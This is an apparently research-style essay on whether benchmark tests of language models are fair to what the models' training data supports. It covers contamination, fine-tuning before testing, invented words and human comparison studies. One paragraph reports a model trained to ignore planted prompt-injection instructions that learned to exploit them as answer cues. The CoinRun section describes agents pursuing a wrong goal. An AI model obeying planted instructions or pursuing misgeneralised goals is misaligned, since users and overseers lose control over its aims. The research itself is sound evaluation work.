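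The 90.0% also needs some caution. Of the 200 test pairs, 152 involve "dog" or "building", and Geiger and colleagues chose the amount of added training partly by the test score. They themselves call such scores weak evidence of how a model reaches its answers. They therefore swapped internal states between BERT's runs on different pairs and checked whether its answers changed as the intended rule predicts. The largest group of pairs for which this always worked had 98 members. That is far more than chance would produce, but still a small part of MoNLI. (They could afford to check only one location in the network thoroughly.)

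### Training on the test itself

A more extreme version of the method trains a model on the test questions and compares it with a model trained normally. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, call the difference the Oracle Performance Gap:

gap = (*T* − *N*) / *T*

Here *N* is the test score of the model trained on the training split, and *T* is the test score of the model trained on the test split. A large gap means that the model trained on the test split learned something that the other model did not.

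Chen and colleagues measured the gap for small language models from the Qwen2.5 family. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each question several times and training reinforces the attempts with the right final answer. The results for the model with 7 billion parameters were:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training split | Trained on test split | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
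| MATH (competition problems) | 68.8% | 74.8% | 74.4% | −0.5% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 88.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepScaler (mixed mathematics) | 35.7% | 44.7% | 42.6% | −5.1% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2% | 75.1% | 75.6% | 0.7% |

Chen and colleagues found that training a model on the test questions with reinforcement learning gave almost no advantage. When they trained the same model to imitate written solutions, the advantage was 35% on MATH and 36% on DeepScaler. They conclude that, for reinforcement learning, keeping test questions out of training is no longer enough to make these benchmarks a useful measure of generalisation.

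That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. A model that had memorised the MATH test would score 100%, but the model trained on that test still got a quarter of the questions wrong. The small gap may therefore be due as much to how little this kind of training makes a model memorise as to the benchmark. The contrast with imitation is also less clear, because in five of the six comparisons both models scored below the untrained model, including the one that had imitated solutions to the test questions.

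The HeadQA result is the most informative about fairness, because training on the training split and training on the test questions each improved the score by about 23 points. The training split evidently helped this method as much as the test questions could, so a mismatch between the splits is a poor explanation for the remaining errors. A large difference between the two improvements would be harder to interpret, since it could come from evidence missing from the training split or from memorised test answers.

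Follow-up tests found failures that the benchmarks had missed. In one test, Chen and colleagues replaced a rule in each MATH problem with an invented one, such as a new order of operations, and accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. Missing information is unlikely to explain these errors, because each problem stated the new rule.

### Does a quick repair show that the test was unfair?

Liu and colleagues' procedure takes its added examples from the challenge set, so a model can improve by learning quirks of that set. They suspected this with Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test in which a misleading sentence always comes at the end of the passage, because a model could learn to ignore the last sentence. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) checked this in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* by shuffling the sentences. After fine-tuning on 700 ordinary challenge examples, their model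 gained 10.3 points on the ordinary challenge set but only 4.9 on the shuffled one. About half of the apparent improvement therefore depended on the misleading sentence's position.

Changing the content of the examples can expose a similar problem. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on statements with "more than" and "less than". It did well after 10,000 examples, which by Liu and colleagues' reasoning would point to a gap in the original data. They then trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on 60 to 79 or 200 to 299. Accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. Rozen and colleagues concluded that the model had mostly memorised pairs of numbers and had an inherent weakness. The results support the conclusion about memorisation well, but the inherent weakness is less certain, because examples with numbers from 30 to 49 don't show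 how larger numbers are ordered, so BERT would have had to know that from pretraining.

The same control can also provide evidence of a data gap. Rozen and colleagues taught BERT how "I baked him a cake" relates to "I baked a cake for him", and it then did about as well with verbs missing from the added examples as with verbs that appeared in them. It had more trouble generalising from simple sentences to complex ones.

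A model may also swap one shortcut for another. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) trained small networks to recognise lists of numbers with some property, such as two equal neighbours. In the initial data, every list with the property contained a 2 and no other list did, so "contains a 2" fitted as well as the intended rule. They then added lists that had the property but no 2. When these made up no more than about 1% of the training data, they raised accuracy on lists of that kind, but accuracy on lists with neither the property nor a 2 stayed flat or fell. The networks seemed to have switched from "no 2 means no" to "no 2 means yes". With more examples, all the scores rose together. Testing only lists with the property but no 2 would not have shown whether the networks had learned the intended rule or a new shortcut.

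Current models can make the same kind of switch. *Zuse* (2026) describes training a Qwen3.5 model to answer multiple-choice questions while ignoring instructions planted in the text. The share of planted instructions it followed fell from 37.6% to 0.2%. But its accuracy was 81.7% with planted instructions and only 75.6% without them, which should not happen if it was ignoring them. Every planted instruction in training had named a wrong option, so the model could use the instructions to rule options out. In a new run, some instructions named the right option, and accuracy was lower with instructions (71.9%) than without them (75.5%). The new run also differed in one other respect, but the higher accuracy with instructions in the first run is a clear enough warning sign on its own.

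Adding examples can also turn a structural test into a lexical one. Moisio and colleagues raised this objection to the "beside" experiment on COGS. A researcher can avoid the problem by adding examples of one structure to the training data and testing the model on others.

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested whether extra training examples would improve BERT's accuracy on HANS. HANS is a challenge set for detecting models that treat a sentence as entailing any other sentence made of the same words, for example by predicting that "the lawyer saw the actor" entails "the actor saw the lawyer". The researchers added up to 1,215 pairs to MultiNLI in which the subject and object had swapped places. Accuracy on HANS cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer rose from 28% to 73%, and performance on MultiNLI did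 not suffer. Accuracy also rose on structures the added pairs had not targeted, from 33% to 83% for sentences with relative clauses and from 41% to 89% for those with prepositional phrases.

As a control, Min and colleagues scrambled the words of some pairs and gave them random labels. This did not help, so showing BERT that word order could change the answer was not enough. They conclude that BERT already represented much of the relevant syntax but had not learned from MultiNLI to use it for inference. Passive sentences were an exception. Accuracy on them was still only 13%, and BERT may lack the syntactic knowledge they require.

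*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), which introduced HANS, reports a related control. When the researchers added most of the thirty HANS sentence types to BERT's training data and withheld the rest, BERT did well on some withheld types but scored 0% on passives that entail the second sentence. The added data included many passives with the opposite answer, and BERT had probably learned a new wrong rule from them. A withheld type is therefore a fair check only if the added examples don't support the opposite answer.

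A repair that passes all these controls shows that the model can learn the rule once it has better evidence, which is one reason to fine-tune all models alike before comparing them. It doesn't show that the original evidence was insufficient. In the original HANS results, for example, SPINN, a network that builds a tree for each sentence, did markedly better on some of the shortcuts than two other networks trained on the same MultiNLI data. The data evidently contained some useful evidence that the other two had not learned from.

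To find out whether the original data was sufficient, a researcher can train a learner with different built-in assumptions on that data alone, as the SPINN comparison did. If the learner succeeds, as the COGS parsers did, the data was enough given those assumptions. If it fails, the question stays open unless the researcher also shows that the data fits two conflicting rules. Someone who knows English needs no extra examples to see that the phrase "and false is not true" adds nothing, but ESIM needed about 100. The training data therefore had a gap for ESIM, but not for every possible learner.

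## What if nobody knows what the model was trained on?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers chose every training example. They can't do that with a large language model that somebody else has built. Its developer pretrains it on a vast amount of text, and an evaluator can add at most a small training set. The pretraining text may supply evidence that the small training set lacks. It may also contain cases that the evaluator meant to hold out, and the evaluator often has no way to find out.

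A pretrained model's correct answers are hard to interpret, because its training data may have included something very close to the test case. Its failures are harder to blame on missing data, because a web-sized corpus contains nearly every common word and structure of English. The difficulty is usually the reverse for a network trained from scratch, which can't have seen the held-out answers before but may fail because its training data didn't support them.

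### Evidence about sentence structure

Jabbar and colleagues, who argue that the subject-phrase test is unfair to networks trained from scratch, welcome the extra evidence that pretraining provides. They ran the ReCOGS version of the test on T5-base, a 220-million-parameter Transformer pretrained on English web text. After fine-tuning on the ReCOGS training set, T5 got 76% of the subject-phrase sentences right, against 0% for the network that Wu and colleagues had trained from scratch. T5 also did better with names that occur only in isolation in the training set (96% against 87% as subjects, 91% against 50% as objects), but it improved by far the most on subject phrases.

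They argue that this help with grammar doesn't spoil the test of meaning. Web text surely includes many sentences like "The cake on the table burned", so T5 already knew that such phrases can modify subjects. It could not have known how to turn them into logical forms, because the T5 paper appeared in October 2019 and COGS a year later. T5 had to learn that mapping from the ReCOGS training set, which never shows the logical form of a subject with a prepositional phrase.

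T5's pretraining data was collected before COGS was released in 2020, so it can't include the COGS examples. Newer models are pretrained on more recent web text, which may include COGS sentences together with their logical forms.

Pretraining alone was also not enough, since Yao and Koller's pretrained models completely failed the original COGS version of this test. The changes in ReCOGS did little for networks trained from scratch, so T5's 76% seems to depend on both those changes and the knowledge of English.

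### When the held-out word was never held out

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky raised the opposite worry in 2022, that a pretrained model may already have seen what the test withholds. COGS keeps "hedgehog" out of object position in training, but T5's pretraining text runs to about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and almost certainly includes sentences with "hedgehog" as an object. Extra exposure to a word can help even if the word never appears in the withheld position. When Kim and Linzen raised the number of training examples for each such word from one to 100, all three of their networks did significantly better on lexical cases.

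Psychologists avoid this problem with invented words. In a 1958 test, Jean Berko showed children a "wug" and asked what two of them are called. A child who answers "wugs" can't be remembering the plural, whereas a child who says "slugs" might be.

The 2022 experiments did the same for T5. In one version, the researchers replaced each controlled word, in both the sentences and the logical forms, with a string of letters such as "bahufowu", after checking that the string did not occur in the pretraining text. T5 splits such a string into pieces already in its vocabulary. In the other version, they added a new entry to T5's vocabulary for each word. The network represents each entry by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the researchers tried several starting values for the new embeddings, including random values and the average of the existing embeddings.

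They also wrote a control test that puts the controlled words in the same positions as in training, but in new sentences. It measures how hard the words are when nothing else is new. The results for T5-base were:

| Controlled words | Lexical cases (new positions) | Control test (familiar positions) | All 21 COGS cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 96.3% | 97.3% | 83.3% |
| New strings of letters (four kinds) | 74.0–79.8% | 69.9–78.3% | 64.2–69.2% |
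| New entries, random start | 36.8% | 79.3% | 32.3% |
| New entries, average start | 7.0% | 37.9% | 6.0% |

(The first row implies that T5 got only about 5% on the three structural cases, which fits Yao and Koller's results.)

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky conclude that earlier work had overestimated how well pretrained models generalise, by 14 to 19 points with the new strings and about 51 with the new entries. Scores did fall, but the control test suggests a different explanation for the second row. T5 did no worse with new strings in new positions than in familiar ones, so its trouble was with the strings themselves. The lower scores are poor evidence that T5 had earlier succeeded by remembering "hedgehog" as an object, because familiarity with real words helped it in every position.

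With the random start, accuracy on the new vocabulary entries was 42 points lower in new positions than in familiar ones, which shows a separate problem with position.

### Are invented words fair to a pretrained model?

A new vocabulary entry might put a pretrained model at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with generalisation. With new entries, a version of T5-small without any pretraining got 87.4% of the lexical cases right, while the fully pretrained version got 32.6% after fine-tuning on the same data.

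The training data was evidently sufficient for a network of this design, so the test isn't unfair in the sense used here, and the pretrained model failed for some other reason. About 97% of its answers to the lexical cases contained at least one of the new entries, so it was able to produce them. It more likely failed because pretraining had tuned the whole network to a fixed set of embeddings, and brief exposure to a new embedding was not enough to integrate it. A network trained from scratch avoids this problem because it learns all its words together.

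That is a narrow weakness in the model. Changing only the starting values raised T5-base's overall score from 6% to 32%, although those values gave the model no evidence about any word. Comparing pretrained and untrained networks on new entries is weak evidence of which would better handle an unfamiliar word in ordinary text. New strings are closer to that situation. With either new entries or new strings, a researcher needs the control in familiar positions to interpret the result.

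Invented words also can't fix the subject-phrase test. A designer can replace "hedgehog" with a made-up noun, but putting "on the table" after a subject is still ordinary English grammar.

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) extended the string replacement from COGS to SCAN and to GeoQuery, a set of questions about geography. Pretrained models' scores again dropped sharply, while those of models trained from scratch did not. The replacement also changed how the models ranked, as measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two tests rank all models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Between the original and altered tests, τ was about 0.60 on COGS, 0.54–0.69 on GeoQuery and 0.23–0.29 on SCAN. By comparison, repeating a test with different random seeds gave an average τ of 0.76. These figures are rough because they cover only six kinds of model,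 but a ranking that depends on the choice of nouns is weak evidence of which model generalises best.

Pretraining also has benefits beyond hidden exposure to particular words. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, also did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made performance worse. Some of what a model learns from text must therefore be more general than how to use particular English words.

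Jabbar and colleagues answer the objection about exposure by arguing that only examples pairing sentences with logical forms would compromise the tests. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky had already rejected that position. They want to know whether someone who understands "Mary saw John" can thereby understand "John saw Mary", and having already seen the second kind of sentence invalidates the test, with or without its meaning. The two groups want to measure different abilities. T5's 76% is good evidence that a model can attach a new notation to grammar it already knows, but it is no evidence that the model could have worked out that piece of grammar from sentences that lack it, which is what Kim and Linzen built the test to examine.

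### Training on the test task

Models also differ in how much practice they have had with the kind of task in a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Developers may put instructions and question-answer pairs into the pretraining text, or choose the mix of text by how well it improves benchmark scores, without any test questions leaking. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that goes further, selecting pretraining documents for their similarity to benchmark questions. None of this is cheating, but a model with less practice may score low because it lacked evidence about the task.

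Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. One was GSM8K, the set of school word problems. The other was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They fitted the accuracy *A* of each model with the formula

*A* = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*.

Here *C* is the computation used for pretraining, *c* is the point at which models start to do better than chance, and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead at equal computation. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

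Their remedy is to give every model more practice. They fine-tuned all 56 on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, then tested them again. Inoculation uses added examples to find out why one model fails, whereas this method uses them to put all models on an equal footing. The newer models' lead all but vanished:

| Test | Lead of newer models | Size of the difference after equal fine-tuning |
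|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The last two rows come from a check that changed the question format. ARC (school-level questions) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally score a model by which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer and older models did about equally well when scored that way, but a large gap appeared when the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does. Conversely, the gap on MMLU nearly disappeared when they dropped the multiple-choice format. Memorising MMLU would not explain why the newer models took the lead on ARC when its format changed, so they were mostly better at multiple-choice questions in general.

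The researchers also created the gap on purpose. They fine-tuned some of the older models on the task data, and these scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without this fine-tuning. The lead disappeared when the researchers trained both groups further.

The explanation is more convincing for MMLU than for GSM8K. Practice with multiple-choice questions is easy to separate from knowledge of history or medicine, but the older models may have learned some mathematics by practising on 600,000 problems. If so, the newer models were better at mathematics at the start, and the fine-tuning let the older ones catch up.

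Without practice, a model can seem to lack an ability it has. Among the older models, accuracy on MMLU rose above chance only at about the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice examples, accuracy rose above chance at about the scale of Pythia 410M, a model about seventeen times smaller.

### Do the rankings become more trustworthy?

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's own training set, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. The average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.52 without this step and 0.76 with it, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time with fine-tuning,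 compared with 76% without it.

Zhang and colleagues say that the method measures a model's potential, and that direct testing is still the right way to measure its current performance. They also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, so the method may work less well on other benchmarks.

Closer agreement between rankings does not necessarily improve our understanding of generalisation. After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and that factor rises with the amount of computation used in pretraining. The harmonised rankings may therefore largely reflect pretraining computation. They are useful for choosing a model to adapt, but less useful for judging whether a model can handle a particular held-out structure.

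A model's score after practice can depend on which practice material is chosen. Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several collections, and its accuracy on 500 competition problems varied by over 16% depending on the collection (*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*). Many benchmarks also have no training set, or have one that does not match the test.

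Their alternative needs a single labelled example. They first train the model on that example with reinforcement learning, then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding it when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. Changing the initial example moved the score by less than 1%. To check that the model was not just adapting to particular questions, they trained it on half of a test and scored it on the other half, with nearly identical results.

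Wang and Heckel then compared a 7-billion-parameter base model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the originally reported results, the fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points. After every model had practised, the lead almost disappeared, although one version trained on a stronger model's solutions kept a consistent advantage.

Equal practice makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't suit every test. Practice on subject phrases invalidates a test of whether a model can handle them without having seen any. A designer can still give practice with the format and notation, but it must not include the held-out structure.

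### What a known corpus makes possible

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition first held in 2023, avoids the problem by specifying the pretraining text. According to *Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge* (2023), entrants train a language model on one of two published collections, with about 10 million and 98 million words. Film subtitles make up almost a third of the text, and the rest includes children's books, simple encyclopedia articles and speech to children. *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023), by one team of entrants, compares the amount of text to what a child is likely to hear by the age of 13.

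The BabyLM organisers have the whole training text, so they can check the test against it. They keep a test item only if every word in it occurs at least twice in the smaller collection. In 2024 they added a collection with images, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes a stricter rule that requires every word to occur at least twice in both that collection and the smaller one. The filter removes items that a model would fail only because a word was missing from its training text. But nobody can compare the filtered scores with published results on the full benchmarks.

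*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) acknowledges that the filter controls only vocabulary. Test sentences still differ from the training text in length, grammar and style, so the filter catches only one cause of missing support. A test item on whether "the asleep cat" is good English would pass the filter even if "asleep" occurred only twice in the collection, both times after a verb. Ten million words are few enough that the organisers could also search the collection for each structure in the test.

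Jabbar and colleagues recommend this kind of training for tests of compositional generalisation because it gives models a realistic sample of the language. A designer could also check whether the sample contains subjects with prepositional phrases, whereas they can only assume this for T5. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the tasks for this year's round of the challenge.

Some much larger models now have public training data as well. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) checked 200,000 model outputs for text copied from complete training datasets. The largest dataset, used for the open model Olmo 3, has about 6 trillion tokens. Searching for exact wording is therefore feasible even at that scale, but it misses paraphrased questions.

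*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for reworded test items in Olmo 3's training data. The researchers converted 1% of the pretraining text, and all the data from later training stages, into embeddings, which place passages with similar meanings close together. They found the closest matches to each test item and had another language model judge whether they were equivalent. Every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, had at least one equivalent, as did 76% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. In the data for one later stage, they found exact copies of 70% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which Olmo's developers had reported results.

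They found no equivalents for MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems, so they used it to measure the effect of exposure to equivalents. They fine-tuned Olmo on reworded versions of half of the problems, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half and by the same amount on the half that Olmo had not seen, but stayed flat on a similar benchmark. A model can evidently gain about 20 percentage points on questions absent from its training data by training on others from the same benchmark. Part of the gain may come from the quality of the solutions, since it was larger when a better model wrote them.

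The pattern had exceptions. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles gave almost no benefit, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy from 37% to 28%. Training on reworded MBPP problems also raised the score on a different programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks like broader learning.

Searches of this kind are much better at proving exposure than at ruling it out. Finding one equivalent passage shows that the model had relevant evidence. Finding none in a 1% sample leaves the other 99% unchecked, and a search can also miss a passage that supports the answer but doesn't resemble the question. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) describes building tables that link a model's outputs to how often the relevant text occurred as largely infeasible at the scale of modern training data.

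Outsiders have even less information about what closed models were trained on. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a test that hides one of the options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to restore it. Leading commercial models restore missing MMLU options far more often than they would by chance, which suggests that they have seen the questions. A model that fails the test may still have seen them, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

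Developers can at least check the data they add themselves. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all of its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical wording, near-copies and similar meaning. This check does not cover the data the underlying model was trained on earlier.

An evaluator who can't find out what a model saw in earlier training can still hold that exposure constant. *Memory Dial* (2026) trains several variants of the same starting model and compares only those variants. They all share the starting model's exposure, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them. The same design would work for the tests discussed here. A researcher could fine-tune copies of one pretrained model with and without a particular kind of evidence and compare the results. The comparison would show how much the evidence helps a model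 with that unknown history, but not whether the held-out cases were new to the model.

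## Is an unsupported test ever worth running?

An unsupported test can be useful, even though a low score on it doesn't prove that a model learned badly. Researchers defend such tests on three grounds: people give the expected answers without the evidence missing from the training data, a model's answers show which rule it tends to learn, and similar cases will come up in use. Each is a good reason to run a test, but each also limits what we can conclude from a low score.

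### People make the same leap

Kim and Smolensky (2024), in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, put people in roughly the position of a network facing the COGS subject-phrase test. They accept that the COGS training sentences fit two rules, and see this as the point of the test rather than a flaw. They were concerned that nobody had checked whether people, given so little evidence, choose the rule in the answer key.

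The researchers taught adults an artificial language with eight invented words: five nouns for shapes, two verbs meaning "hit" and "hop", and an adjective. The verb comes first, then the subject, then the object, and a hyphen attaches the adjective to the end of its noun. The researchers assigned the meanings at random, but suppose that "blick" means hit, "fim" circle, "dap" square and "zog" blue. "Blick fim dap-zog" then means that a circle hits a blue square. In training, the adjective modified only the object of a sentence, never the subject. To say that a blue circle hits a square, a participant had to produce "blick fim-zog dap", a structure they had not been trained on.

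Participants learned from 20 short videos. For each one they guessed the sentence, and after a wrong guess they saw the right sentence and had to type it before going on. A list of all eight words stayed on the screen, but it gave meanings only for the shapes. The test had 14 videos and no feedback. Five were repeats from training, five were new but needed only familiar structures, and four needed the adjective on the subject or on both nouns.

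In the first experiment, the adjective meant "blue". English speakers already use colour words to describe subjects, so they might have carried over an English habit. The second experiment therefore used an adjective for a shape that cracked because of the collision. English speakers can say "The man wiped the table clean", where the object changes, but not "The man wiped the table exhausted" to mean that the wiping exhausted him. Kim and Smolensky reasoned that knowing English would make participants less likely to use such an adjective on a subject.

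They analysed only the people who got all five repeated videos right:

| | Colour | Cracking |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 73 | 122 |
| People with usable data | 68 | 112 |
| People with all repeated videos right | 26 (38%) | 55 (49%) |
| Accuracy on new videos, familiar structure | 98% | 94% |
| Accuracy on new videos, new structure | 88% | 68% |
| Learners who used the new structure every time | 85% | 47% |

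In the cracking experiment, another 38% of the successful learners used the new structure at least once, and 13% (seven people) never did. Those seven had learned the language as well as the others, but they never used the adjective with a subject, and nothing in their training showed that this was wrong.

Most successful learners still preferred the general rule. Both success rates on the new structure were significantly above 50%, the rate Kim and Smolensky would expect if people chose between the two rules at random. This baseline is demanding, because someone typing random words would almost never produce the right sentence. The task was also harder than COGS in one respect, because participants had to decide for themselves that the new structure was allowed, whereas a COGS model receives it as input and only has to interpret it.

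The study has some weaknesses as a guide to COGS. More than half of the participants failed to learn the language, and those who succeeded may also have been the most willing to recombine its parts. The study used an adjective as the modifier instead of a prepositional phrase, because only 10% of people learned the language in pilot runs with prepositional phrases. In the cracking experiment, the success rate differed significantly between two versions of the language that paired words and meanings differently, though it was above 50% in both.

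Jabbar and colleagues make two objections. The first is that adults come to the experiment with a lifetime of language, which gives them knowledge they can extend and an ability to learn from a few examples. A network trained from scratch has neither. The other is that nobody knows what participants meant by the adjective in the second experiment. "Blick fim-zog dap" could stand for "The broken circle hit the square" or "The circle that broke hit the square", both of which are ordinary English. If participants understood it either way, English would have helped them.

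The second objection is plausible, and the participants' explanations do not settle it. When Kim and Smolensky asked what the word meant, many wrote just "broken" or "break", and one wrote "some adjective meaning broke". The researchers warn that these answers may be approximations because English has no exact equivalent.

The first objection matters more, because it would stand even if the second experiment had worked perfectly. Changing the word order and the meaning of the adjective may stop people from copying a particular English sentence, but it cannot remove their experience that a noun phrase which works in one position usually works in others. Jabbar and colleagues say it is too early to conclude whether models generalise like people, because it is so hard to give people the same limited knowledge as an untrained network.

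Moisio and colleagues side with Kim and Smolensky because readers cope easily with unfamiliar structures, but those readers have already met modifiers in many positions. Kim and Smolensky add that nobody could hear modifiers in every possible position before concluding that a modified noun phrase can go wherever a plain one can. That is a good argument for structural tests in general, but it does not show that a learner should generalise to other positions after seeing modifiers in only one.

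The two camps are partly answering different questions. Kim and Smolensky say that the test is fair "insofar as we are interested in human-like compositional generalization". They are judging models against human preferences, so a model can fail even if its training data didn't determine the answer. They argue that a model with human-like preferences would also do better with scarce data, and that tests with little evidence encourage researchers to build such models. But preferring the general rule is not always right, as "the asleep cat" shows.

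### Ambiguous data reveals a learner's bias

If the training data fits two rules, a test on which they disagree can show which one the learner picked. Linguists have long used this idea in a debate about how children learn grammar. English speakers turn "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into a question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" A child who had heard only simpler questions could just as well have learned to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, which would give "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that rule out this second rule, yet all learn the right one, so they must have an innate preference for rules based on sentence structure. Other linguists dispute how rare such sentences are.

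*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) used the same ambiguity to study neural networks. The networks either copied a sentence or turned it into a question, depending on a marker at the end. In training, sentences with a relative clause on the subject, such as "that don't dance", appeared only as sentences to copy. The first auxiliary was therefore also the main one in every training question, so both rules fitted perfectly. In the test, the networks had to turn sentences with a relative clause on the subject into questions.

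McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each question, which is enough to tell the two rules apart. Most networks almost never got a whole test question exactly right, because they cut sentences short or confused similar words. But nearly all of them began over 98% of their questions with one of the two auxiliaries in the sentence. If the researchers had required an exact match, as COGS does, almost every network would have scored about zero, and the scores would not have shown which rule each network preferred.

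A second task checked whether a preference for structure went beyond questions. The networks had to put past-tense sentences into the present, and the training data did not show whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. For "My zebra by the yaks swam", the first rule gives "swims" and the second gives "swim". McCoy and colleagues trained each type of network 100 times on each task. The table shows the median share of test items on which some of them followed the structural rule:

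| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2% | 4% |
| GRU | 1% | 4% |
| GRU with attention by position | 78% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent network with attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| GRU built around the correct sentence tree | 99% | 94% |

(GRUs and simple recurrent networks process a sentence word by word, as LSTMs do. Attention lets a network look back at earlier words, which it can select by their position or by their content.)

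Despite scoring 1%, the GRU learned a rule that fits its training data as well as the structural rule does. It moved the first auxiliary about 99% of the time. If the answer key had followed that rule, the GRU would have scored about 99% and the tree-based network about 1%. The scores show which rule each network follows, and they measure success only if there is a separate reason to want the structural rule, such as that English speakers use it.

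McCoy and colleagues also showed that a network can learn a rule it does not prefer. When they added training examples that fit only one of the two rules, the plain GRU and the tree-based GRU both chose the right first word 100% of the time, whichever rule the examples supported. On the tense task, the plain GRU reached 91% and the tree-based GRU 99% with either rule.

Other runs narrowed down where the preference for structure came from. Given sentences with their structure marked by brackets, the plain GRU followed the structural rule on only 35% of questions and never on the tense task. A tree-based network given the wrong trees followed it on only 5% of questions and 7% of the tense task. Only the tree-based network with the correct trees showed the structural preference on both tasks.

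One cannot simply attribute such a preference to an architecture. The simple recurrent network in the table ranged from 17% to 90% on questions across runs that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the examples. The table also shows that a preference on one task may not carry over to another, so a single ambiguous test is poor evidence of a general bias. A bias can also change with training. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) reports that pretraining gives sequence-to-sequence models a preference for hierarchical structure.

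The COGS subject-phrase test could serve the same purpose if researchers worked out what each rival rule predicts and counted how often the answers match each prediction.

### Deployment will include such cases

A system in use may meet cases that its training data left open, whether or not a test of those cases would be fair. In the computer game CoinRun, for example, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places.

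The agents still played well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always led to the same reward. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that gets stuck.

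A raw score can look like partial success even when the agent is not pursuing the goal. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50% because the coin often lay in its path. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept running after passing it.

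In the training levels, the coin was also always next to the end wall, so the agent could have learned the wrong goal "go to the wall" instead of "go right". Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so it was heading right and not for the wall. McCoy and colleagues used the same method on sentences.

In another of their games, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. This is a failure only if somebody wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and neither the training data nor the test determines which was wanted. An unsupported test can serve as a warning only if the right answer comes from another source, such as what the system's users need.

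### Tests of models that judge other models

Developers of language models face a more serious version of the problem. They often train a reward model to judge which of two responses is better, then use its judgements to train or monitor other systems. People can check a reward model's training examples only on tasks they can judge themselves. If AI systems become too capable for people to evaluate, reward models will have to extend what they learned to tasks nobody can grade.

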